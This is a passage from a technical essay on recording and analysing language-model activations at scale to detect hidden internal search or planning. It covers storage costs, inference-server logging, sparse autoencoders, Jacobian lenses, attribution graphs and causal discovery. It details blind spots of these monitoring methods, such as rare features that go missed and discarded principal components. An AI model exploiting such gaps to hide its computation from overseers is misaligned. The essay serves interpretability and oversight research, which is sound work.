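Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The interpretability company saved activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. After compression, they took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Sixty layers at the same rate would take up about 2 petabytes. Storing that would cost $40,000 a month at the assumed price, which a well-funded research group could afford.

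Researchers can already record nearly all the activations of small and medium-sized models on a chosen body of text, but storing every activation from a large commercial service would be impractical.

Reading the data back would also be slow. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep one SAE supplied during training. At that speed, reading Goodfire's 33 terabytes once would take about eight and a half hours. Reading a single day of data from the trillion-token service would take 39 years, or two weeks with a thousand parallel reads at that speed.

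Data prepared for SAEs may also be in the wrong form for studying search. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million and left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Shuffling works for an SAE because it processes each vector separately, but someone following a plan across tokens needs the original order and can't restore it if the shuffled vectors have no labels.

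### Getting the numbers off the GPU

Large models run on inference servers, programs that rearrange incoming work to keep expensive GPUs busy. Recording complicates this because moving data from a GPU to the rest of the computer is slow. If the model has to wait for each transfer, most of the server's speed disappears. Goodfire modified an open-source inference server called SGLang so that the model never waits:

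1. At the chosen layer, the GPU copies the activations into a spare area of its own memory, which the server has reserved in advance. This is quick because the data stays on the GPU, and the forward pass can continue.
2. The server adds a small entry to a queue. The entry holds the copy's location, the details needed to trace its tokens, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for that signal, then moves the data into a reserved block of main memory that supports fast transfers from the GPU.
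4. Another thread sorts the data, compresses it and writes it to disk. It collects data into large batches, since the disk and the model rarely run at the same speed.

It also matters where in the computation the activations are copied. Goodfire split Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and computes part of every result. Copying before the GPUs combine these parts would give eight partial vectors, and copying from all eight GPUs afterward would give eight identical vectors. Goodfire copied the residual stream after the GPUs had combined the parts.

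The server also packs tokens from different requests into the same block. A block of ten vectors might hold three tokens from one conversation, five from another and two from a third, with nothing in the vectors to show where one conversation ends. Long documents are also split into chunks. With 4,096-token chunks, the hundredth vector of the third chunk belongs to token 8,292 of the document. The writing thread has to split each block by conversation and add the chunk's offset to recover each token's true position. Some of SGLang's bookkeeping fields also change meaning depending on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. An error at this stage would attach correct vectors to the wrong words, and an SAE trained on them might not reveal the mistake.

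With this arrangement, Goodfire recorded 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, the 3 billion tokens would take about 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten. At 100 tokens a second, they would take almost a year.

Goodfire reached this speed partly by preparing all the text beforehand and recording the model's activations only while it processed that text. A transformer can process many tokens of existing text in parallel, a stage known as prefill, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time. To record activations for text the model had generated earlier, Goodfire ran that text through the model again.

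### Recording while the model is in use

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a recorder for live use. DMI-Lib uses a similar chain of buffers but makes copying part of the program that runs on the GPU, so it also works efficiently during generation. The team tested it on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

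Recording one site per layer plus two at the output made batch jobs take 1.0 to 3.3 per cent longer, and recording seven sites per layer, up to 280 in total, added 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. The usual method, which attaches callback functions to the model in the PyTorch programming library, added 34 to 60 per cent in the same seven-site tests. Recording every layer's residual stream in a simulated online service slowed responses by about 6 per cent on average under moderate load.

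Recording all 325 sites, including attention patterns, made the run take about seven to eight times as long when the model only read prompts, which is when it produces activations fastest. The connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine could not carry the data quickly enough, and larger buffers only delayed the slowdown. Yu and colleagues reduced the added time in one such test from 692 per cent to 56 per cent by leaving some requests out of the recording.

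The main tests wrote to memory, so they provide little information about storage. In a separate test with the smallest model, writing to disk added 4.86 per cent, but that run handled only about 1,000 tokens a second. At Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens a second, recording one site per layer in the 80-layer example would produce 18 gigabytes a second, far more than a single ordinary disk can write.

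Larger models may be easier to record in one respect, because the connection has more time to carry each byte. The data per token grows in proportion to the width of the vectors, while the computation per token in an ordinary transformer grows roughly with the square of the width. This advantage is smaller in models like Kimi K2 Thinking that use only some of their weights for each token.

Desai and colleagues have recorded activations from every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model as it generated text, at about 21 tokens a second on four GPUs. Their system copies only the newest token's activations at each step, so it misses almost everything that happens while the model reads the prompt, when a plan could easily form.

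### What cheaper recordings leave out

The table shows the effect of the main ways to reduce storage for a trillion tokens from the 80-layer model, recorded at one site per layer, at the assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. The row for SAE features assumes 100 active features per vector, with 6 bytes to store each feature's index and strength.

| What the recorder keeps | Size | Cost per month |
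|---|---|---|
| All layers, 2 bytes per number | 1.3 EB | $26 million |
| All layers, 1 byte per number | 0.66 EB | $13 million |
| SAE features for all layers | 48 PB | $960,000 |
| One layer | 16 PB | $330,000 |
| All layers, 1 conversation in 1,000 | 1.3 PB | $26,000 |
| Token IDs only | 4 TB | $80 |

Lower precision does the least harm because it keeps every layer, token and conversation. If a model computes in a 16-bit format, storing 2 bytes per number loses nothing. One byte allows only 256 levels. If those levels are spread evenly from −100 to 100, they are about 0.8 apart, and a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. A faint signal spread over many small values could disappear, although scaling each position in the vector separately would help. Lower precision also gives the smallest saving in the table.

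Storing SAE features saves much more space, but it limits the record to what the dictionary can express. Lieberum and colleagues found that a language model predicts text less accurately when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They suspect that even small errors in the residual stream can matter a good deal. A dictionary might reconstruct an unfamiliar kind of search badly, especially if its training data contained few examples. Storing the size of the reconstruction error alongside the features would take another 2 bytes per vector and partly remedy this, because an investigator would know where the dictionary had failed, though not what it had missed. Desai and colleagues compress further by converting each layer's vector into a short list of the words it would predict next, which leaves out anything that doesn't look like a prediction of the next word.

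Recording a single layer can't show how a computation develops from one layer to the next. In the graph models of Saparov and colleagues, a recording of layer 3 would contain sets of reachable vertices but not the merging that produced them. Researchers would also have to choose the layer in advance, which reintroduces the guesswork that a full recording was meant to avoid.

Researchers should check the arithmetic before recording less to save space. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studied two models on 620 short physics prompts and estimated that storing all layers at two positions could take up to 1.57 terabytes. It gave this as the reason for extracting activations one site at a time. By the formula above, the residual stream at every layer for those positions comes to only about 0.6 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The estimate either covers a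 great deal besides the residual stream or is much too high.

Sampling whole conversations preserves the full detail of each one, and for common behaviour it works well. For rare behaviour it doesn't. If a kind of search occurs in $r$ conversations and the recorder keeps each conversation with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one example is

$$1 - (1 - q)^r.$$

If one conversation in a thousand is recorded, a search that occurs 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being captured, and one that occurs ten times has a 1 per cent chance. The sample should also be random. When DMI-Lib falls behind, one of its settings drops the newest requests, which loses data mainly when the system is busy. Another gives priority to requests that match a pattern chosen by the user, which favours conversations that the user already expected to be interesting.

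An investigator could also analyse activations as they arrive and then discard them. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*, describe a system called Aurora that does this to train a small draft model. The draft model guesses a large model's next tokens, so that the large model can check several guesses at once instead of generating each token separately. Wang and colleagues say that storing the activations for this kind of training can take petabytes, so Aurora passes them through a buffer of limited size instead. This works because the designers know in advance what they need from the data, but an investigator who later thought of a new question could not go back and examine the discarded activations.

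### Keeping the text and running the model again

Token IDs and weights determine a transformer's activations almost completely, so a service could store only the text and recompute the activations when needed. Goodfire's 3 billion tokens take about 12 gigabytes as token IDs, while one layer of activations takes 33 terabytes. A copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and one copy is enough to recompute activations for every conversation the model has had.

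Lieberum and colleagues chose to store activations. They calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They add that regenerating makes more sense when disk space is limited, disks are too slow, or researchers know exactly which training runs they want.

Their conclusion doesn't carry over to a firehose recording. They trained many SAEs on the same activations, whereas most of a service's recordings would go unread. Storage costs also rise with every layer kept, while a single rerun computes all the layers. In Goodfire's case, at a GPU price of $2.50 an hour (again illustrative), recomputing the 3 billion tokens would cost about $1,200, as much as storing the single layer for 54 days. Storing sixty layers for the same period would cost sixty times as much, but the rerun would cost only somewhat more, because of the extra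 copying.

Recomputing everything would still be expensive. At Goodfire's speed, processing a trillion tokens a day would keep about 830 machines busy, each with eight GPUs. A thousandth of that volume would take one machine 20 hours. It is therefore more practical to keep all the text, record a random sample of conversations in full, and rerun others when there is a reason to. But if a search leaves no trace in the text and falls outside the sample, nobody will know which conversation to rerun.

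A rerun can also differ from the original. The most basic cause is information missing from the log, which has to include hidden instructions, images, the results of any tools the model used and any changes someone made to its activations at the time. The log also has to identify the exact version of the model because, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies often update models for quality, safety or cost reasons. The rerun must feed in the words the model originally produced rather than generate them again, since one different word can change the rest of the conversation.

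Even with a perfect log, the numbers may not match exactly, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. A server may order its sums differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch. Wang and colleagues list numerical precision, batching and low-level GPU code among the differences between live services and the offline systems used to train draft models.

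Recording activations can change the model's output. In tests by Yu and colleagues on a small model, copying activations at most sites left the output identical to the last bit. Copying the query and key vectors used in attention changed it slightly in 16-bit precision, because the extra step prevented the compiler from merging operations. The difference disappeared in 32-bit precision.

Most of these discrepancies are probably too small to affect an analysis. They matter more where the model picks between nearly equal alternatives. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones process the token, after which the activations may differ noticeably. A search that was nearly tied between two options might also reach a different result. One safeguard is to save one layer's vector for one token in every thousand during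 the original run and compare it with the rerun. For the 80-layer model, this would add about 16 terabytes per trillion tokens.

Some activations don't correspond to any of the saved text. When a service uses a draft model, the large model processes guesses that it then rejects, and the final text omits them. A live recording could include these rejected guesses. An investigator would need to know about them, because the record would show several continuations followed by a choice among them, a pattern caused by the serving software.

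## How can unsupervised methods make the record readable?

Recording even one site per layer while the 80-layer model processes 1,500 tokens produces 120,000 unlabelled vectors of 8,192 numbers each. Unsupervised methods look for structure in these vectors without labels. Each method assumes something about how networks represent things, so traces of search that don't fit the assumption may not appear in the results.

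### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table with one activation vector in each row. It subtracts the average row and finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first 50 directions reduces each vector from 8,192 numbers to 50. A clustering algorithm can then group nearby vectors, and an investigator can read the text that produced each group to guess what its members share.

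Reducing the record with principal component analysis relies on the assumption that the largest differences matter most. Suppose activations vary along one direction with the topic of the text, with a standard deviation of 10, and along a perpendicular direction with the plan the network is forming, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 100 and 1, so topic accounts for 99 per cent of the total. Keeping only enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance would discard the direction that varies with the plan.

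The activation atlas, described in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), was an early unsupervised attempt to map a whole network. Researchers passed a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took one activation vector from a random patch of each. They arranged the vectors on a flat map using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors near each other, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged its vectors and generated an image that would produce roughly that average in the network.

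The atlas of a middle layer has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water further down. Nobody had to specify these categories. Comparing layers shows how concepts combine. For example, sand and water have separate regions in a middle layer but merge in a later one. An atlas also helped explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", an effect few people would have thought to test for.

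An activation atlas would lose most traces of search. It keeps one vector per image, so it can't show a sequence of steps. Averaging mixes rare vectors with their neighbours, and a cell containing two rival options would show a blend of them. An investigator could show the order of steps by drawing one run as a path across the atlas, but a path that looks smooth there may not be smooth in the original activation space.

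*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies similar tools to language models. The system records how strongly each SAE feature responds to each prompt, reduces the table with PCA, links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly linked groups. On Google's Gemma 2 models, these groups matched the language of the prompts better than standard clustering did. The system then tests which features respond more strongly to one category of prompts than to the others, and a language model keeps 0.2 to 4 per cent of these candidates.

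These tests need prompts labeled by category, such as Spanish or French, so the method isn't fully unsupervised. Clustering without labels would probably also find language and topic, since they are among the largest differences between texts. Runs in which the network searched would form their own cluster only if searching changed the activations by a comparable amount.

### Reading a vector as words

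A transformer chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and returns a ranked list of tokens. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is reasonable near the output but often false in earlier layers.

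The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces that assumption with a measured correction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it for Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. The researchers calculated how small changes to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affect the final layer at that token and every later token $t'$, then averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

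$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

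The average shows what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in three contexts, while a push in another changes it by +2, −2 and 0. The averages are 0.7 and 0, so only the direction with the consistent effect counts towards "spider". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds more generally that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, persist over many tokens and agree across contexts. If a network used a representation only for one unusual kind of search, the representation's effects might average out.

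The J-lens is convenient for bulk recordings because an investigator could apply its matrices to stored residual-stream vectors without running the model again. For the 80-layer model, the matrices would take up only about 11 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. At middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model's answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, with randomly chosen replacements, the answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and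 in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

J-space is the researchers' name for the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions. About 25 directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance, but they have a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split it into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

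Variance is a poor guide to importance here, so an analysis that kept only the largest principal components could easily discard important information.

The lens can also show steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 appeared there only in the final layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", including the word before the rhyme. These are traces of sequential calculation and planning, but neither test shows the model choosing among several candidates.

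The lens misses some computations. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used line length in both tasks, but the length appeared in J-space only when the researchers asked about it. The lens might also miss a search that training had made routine.

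The readout is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. To see what happens there, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend. About 38 per cent of the way through, where the lens becomes readable, it began to settle close to one country or the other. Choosing between plans is different from choosing between meanings of a word, but if the network did it just as early, the lens would show mainly the chosen plan.

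In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but to give many false positives and miss some important things. He also places it firmly among methods that find a network's variables rather than its algorithms, which is probably the most important limitation for someone studying search.

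Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small minority of token pairs account for most of the effect, although the average covers every pair of an earlier and a later token. Some of these pairs are neighbouring tokens, where the lens mainly shows what the model is about to write. Others involve a few influential positions, which seem to hold broader concepts. The readout mixes the two, so an investigator might also mistake a prediction of the next word for a plan. Yan and colleagues improved the readout by keeping only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects. They still couldn't separate immediate predictions from broader concepts, because changes that strengthened or weakened one tended to do the same to the other.

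They also calculate that the lens's errors grow with distance from the output, which might explain why the early layers are unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain anything the model could put into words.

Nanda and Yan et al. differ somewhat over why the lens works. Nanda contrasts it with linear regression, which would also pick up whatever tends to accompany a concept later in the computation. He argues that the Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change to the activations. But Yan et al. show that if activations had a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the regression slope. The two views are compatible if real activations are far from Gaussian. The proof also assumes that future outputs depend on a single vector, whereas in a transformer they depend on the other tokens too.

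### Sparse autoencoders

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears only as separate words. An SAE learns its directions from the activations and can in principle find concepts that have no name. It assumes that the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, and that only a few are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

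$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero.

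Suppose an activation has two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3.4, 3.7)$, and a dictionary has three features with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, and the encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying these rows by $\mathbf{x}$ gives −0.3, −1.4 and 5, and ReLU leaves feature strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.25.

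Another encoder could use the other two features, at strengths of 3.4 and 3.7, and reproduce the activation perfectly. Its loss would be 0.2 × 7.1 = 1.42, which is higher than the loss with the single feature, so training would select the single feature despite its small error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.75 with the single feature and 0.71 with the two features, so training would select the two. The number of features found in the activation therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

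Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The output for each vector lists the active features and their strengths, but not what the features mean. To interpret a feature, a language model usually reads passages that activate it strongly and writes a description.

If a network represents each option with its own direction, an SAE might give those options separate features, and an investigator could follow them from token to token without guessing the options beforehand. But the SAE processes each vector separately, so its training doesn't encourage it to find features that explain how one state leads to the next.

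### Can the features be trusted?

A feature can have a convincing description without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random network. The first was the model before training, the second had every weight replaced with random values of similar size, and the third kept the trained token embeddings but randomised everything else. As a control, they ran the trained models on noise that changed every time a token appeared.

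The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, from a description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The control scored near chance. So a high score doesn't show that a feature comes from learned computation.

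The sparsity of text could plausibly explain this result without making the features meaningless. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network may preserve this pattern. An SAE could then describe the random network correctly, even though the network does little of interest. Heap and colleagues also found that in trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features of random networks mostly still respond to only one or a few. The scores don't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. This is encouraging for studying search in games, but a comparison with a random network is still worth making each time.

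Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or allowed each decoder direction to move only a limited distance from its random start. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests.

| Test by Korznikov and colleagues | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
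| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limited-movement version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have room to learn. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. It can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the start. The results show that the tests are weak, which is Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion, but not that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

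A test with known answers gives more reason to worry that SAEs would miss unanticipated search. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each vector, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations quite well while missing nearly all the rare features, so it could miss a search that the network runs only occasionally.

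Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data but with different random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

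The figure depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which builds on Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their overall similarity. It counts a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions give the same pairing and both have a cosine similarity above 0.7, which allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

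Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Using artificial data, they also show that different runs can find the same small subspace but divide it into different features. In that case, it is better to compare subspaces than individual features.

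This should reassure people who want a general description of a network more than those looking for something unusual. A feature active on one token in a million will hardly affect average prediction, however important it is on that token. Ignoring all unstable features could exclude rare internal search along with the rare wording.

Every SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained. In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison, 15 per cent of the variance was missing, whereas all of J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in Claude. This shows that the missing part is large enough to contain something important, though it doesn't show that SAEs miss J-space, because the models and measurements differ. An investigator can at least save the error vector, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and look for patterns in it.

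*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that critics have judged SAEs on the wrong tasks. When researchers already know the concept and want, for example, to detect it or steer a model with it, simpler methods often work better. SAEs are more useful when researchers are trying to discover the concept. The firehose proposal was designed for this situation, and a feature can suggest a good hypothesis even if another training run wouldn't have found it. The argument addresses SAEs' poor results at detecting known concepts, but not the later test with artificial data, which measured discovery directly and found that rare features were missed most often.

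### From active concepts to connected steps

Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't show whether a network is comparing options. Suppose the features active in a chess network are "capture the rook", "retreat the knight" and "king exposed". The network may be comparing two moves and have found that one of them exposes the king. Or it may have already settled on the capture, with the retreat representing the opponent's likely reply and the exposed king describing the current position. The list of features would be the same in both cases, because it shows what the network represents but not how the features affect one another. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens has this limitation. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

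When the lens shows several related words, the model may be representing a category rather than considering each word as an option. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine" when the model had read only the word "shark" in a list. After eight animals, it showed animal words in general, including some that hadn't appeared yet. The researchers think the model was representing the category. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. The lens may therefore be unable to show many unrelated options at once.

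The opposite can happen when a model does have to choose. The researchers told the model that its last choice had made it happy or sad and asked it to consider repeating that choice or switching. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the strategies reversed the choice. The readout contained the result of the decision but little sign of how the model had reached it.

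A method has to connect features across layers to show a comparison. Transcoders are a step towards this. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Both use the same kind of encoder, sparse features and decoder. Each transcoder feature therefore describes part of a calculation. Its encoder direction determines what it responds to, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. Transcoders rely on the assumption that a few features can approximate what the MLP does on any given token.

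A crosscoder instead learns one set of features for several layers. In the usual design, its encoder reads all of those layers together and a separate decoder reconstructs each one:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\ell}.$$

If an option persists through ten layers, a crosscoder can represent it with one feature, while ten separate SAEs would give ten features that somebody has to match up. However, each crosscoder feature has only one strength per token, and its decoders always spread that strength over the layers in the same proportions. It would therefore be hard to tell from a single feature that a network drops an option at layer 12 on one input and at layer 20 on another.

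An attribution graph is a diagram of how transcoder features interact in a single run of the model. Each active feature is a node, and an arrow shows how much it contributes to a later feature or to the output. The calculation holds attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors at their values from that run, which makes the path from one feature to the next linear. For two features at the same token, the contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight, which depends on how closely the earlier feature's decoder direction matches the later feature's encoder direction.

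Suppose the feature "spider" is active at strength 3 and "legs" at 2. If their connections to "eight" are 0.5 and 0.4, "eight" receives 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and becomes active. The graph shows arrows from both features to "eight", whereas an SAE would only list the three features. If the model is searching, we would hope to see arrows from several options to features that evaluate them, and from those features to the final choice, without anyone having to specify the options in advance.

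However, the graph contains only active features, so it omits candidates that the network suppresses. Suppose "legs" also supports "six" with a weight of 0.4, while "spider" opposes it with a weight of −0.4. "Six" then receives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which ReLU sets to zero, and an investigator reading the graph would see only the winning answer. The investigator could also calculate the inputs to inactive features, but a large dictionary has tens of thousands of these features, most of them unrelated to the problem.

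The graph can include a transcoder's errors as separate nodes. These show how much influence the unexplained part had, but not what it represented. The dictionary problems described above can also affect the nodes, since transcoders learn a sparse dictionary from examples.

Attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, so they leave out how the model chooses where to attend. For the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found, a graph could show the copying from one vertex to another, but it would not explain how the model chose the vertex, which is the step that advances the search.

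## Can measuring many variables at once reveal causes without intervening?

Attribution graphs take their arrows from the network's weights. NicholasKees and janus hoped to find causes from recorded values alone. They argued that a correlation between two variables can't show which one causes the other, but that inferring causes can become possible with more than two variables and gets easier as the number grows. A firehose recording might then lead to a causal model without the side effects of interventions.

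Statisticians call inferring causes from measurements without intervening "causal discovery". *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes three decades of work on it. The basic idea is sound, but it is awkward to apply to neural networks.

### How a third variable can help

If two activations rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Measuring a third variable can help distinguish these possibilities because different causal structures produce different patterns of independence. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other's values.

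Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and Z = X OR Y, so Z is 1 unless both coins show 0. When Z = 1, three equally likely combinations remain, and X is 1 in two of them, so the chance that X = 1 is 2/3. If we also learn that Y = 1, only two combinations remain, and the chance falls to 1/2. The coins are independent but become dependent once we know that Z = 1, and this pattern marks Z as their common effect.

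Other structures are harder to identify. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X correctly 90 per cent of the time, and Y copies Z correctly 90 per cent of the time, forming a chain from X to Z to Y. X and Y agree 82 per cent of the time, but become independent once we know Z. Now suppose Z is the fair coin flip, and is the common cause of X and Y, which each copy it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Every combination of X, Y and Z has the same probability as before, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the chain from the common cause.

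Measuring more variables can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose the OR example has a fourth variable, W, which is a copy of Z that is correct 90 per cent of the time. The values of Z and W alone don't show which is the copy. But if W were a cause of Z, then X and W would be separate causes of Z and should be independent, as X and Y are. X and W are correlated, so Z must cause W.

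The PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods that Glymour and colleagues describe, applies this reasoning systematically:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or once the values of some of their neighbours are fixed.
3. Wherever A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, point both arrows at B, unless fixing B was what made A and C independent.
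4. Give a remaining link a direction if the opposite direction would create a common effect that step 3 has ruled out.

Some links may still have no direction at the end, as in the chain.

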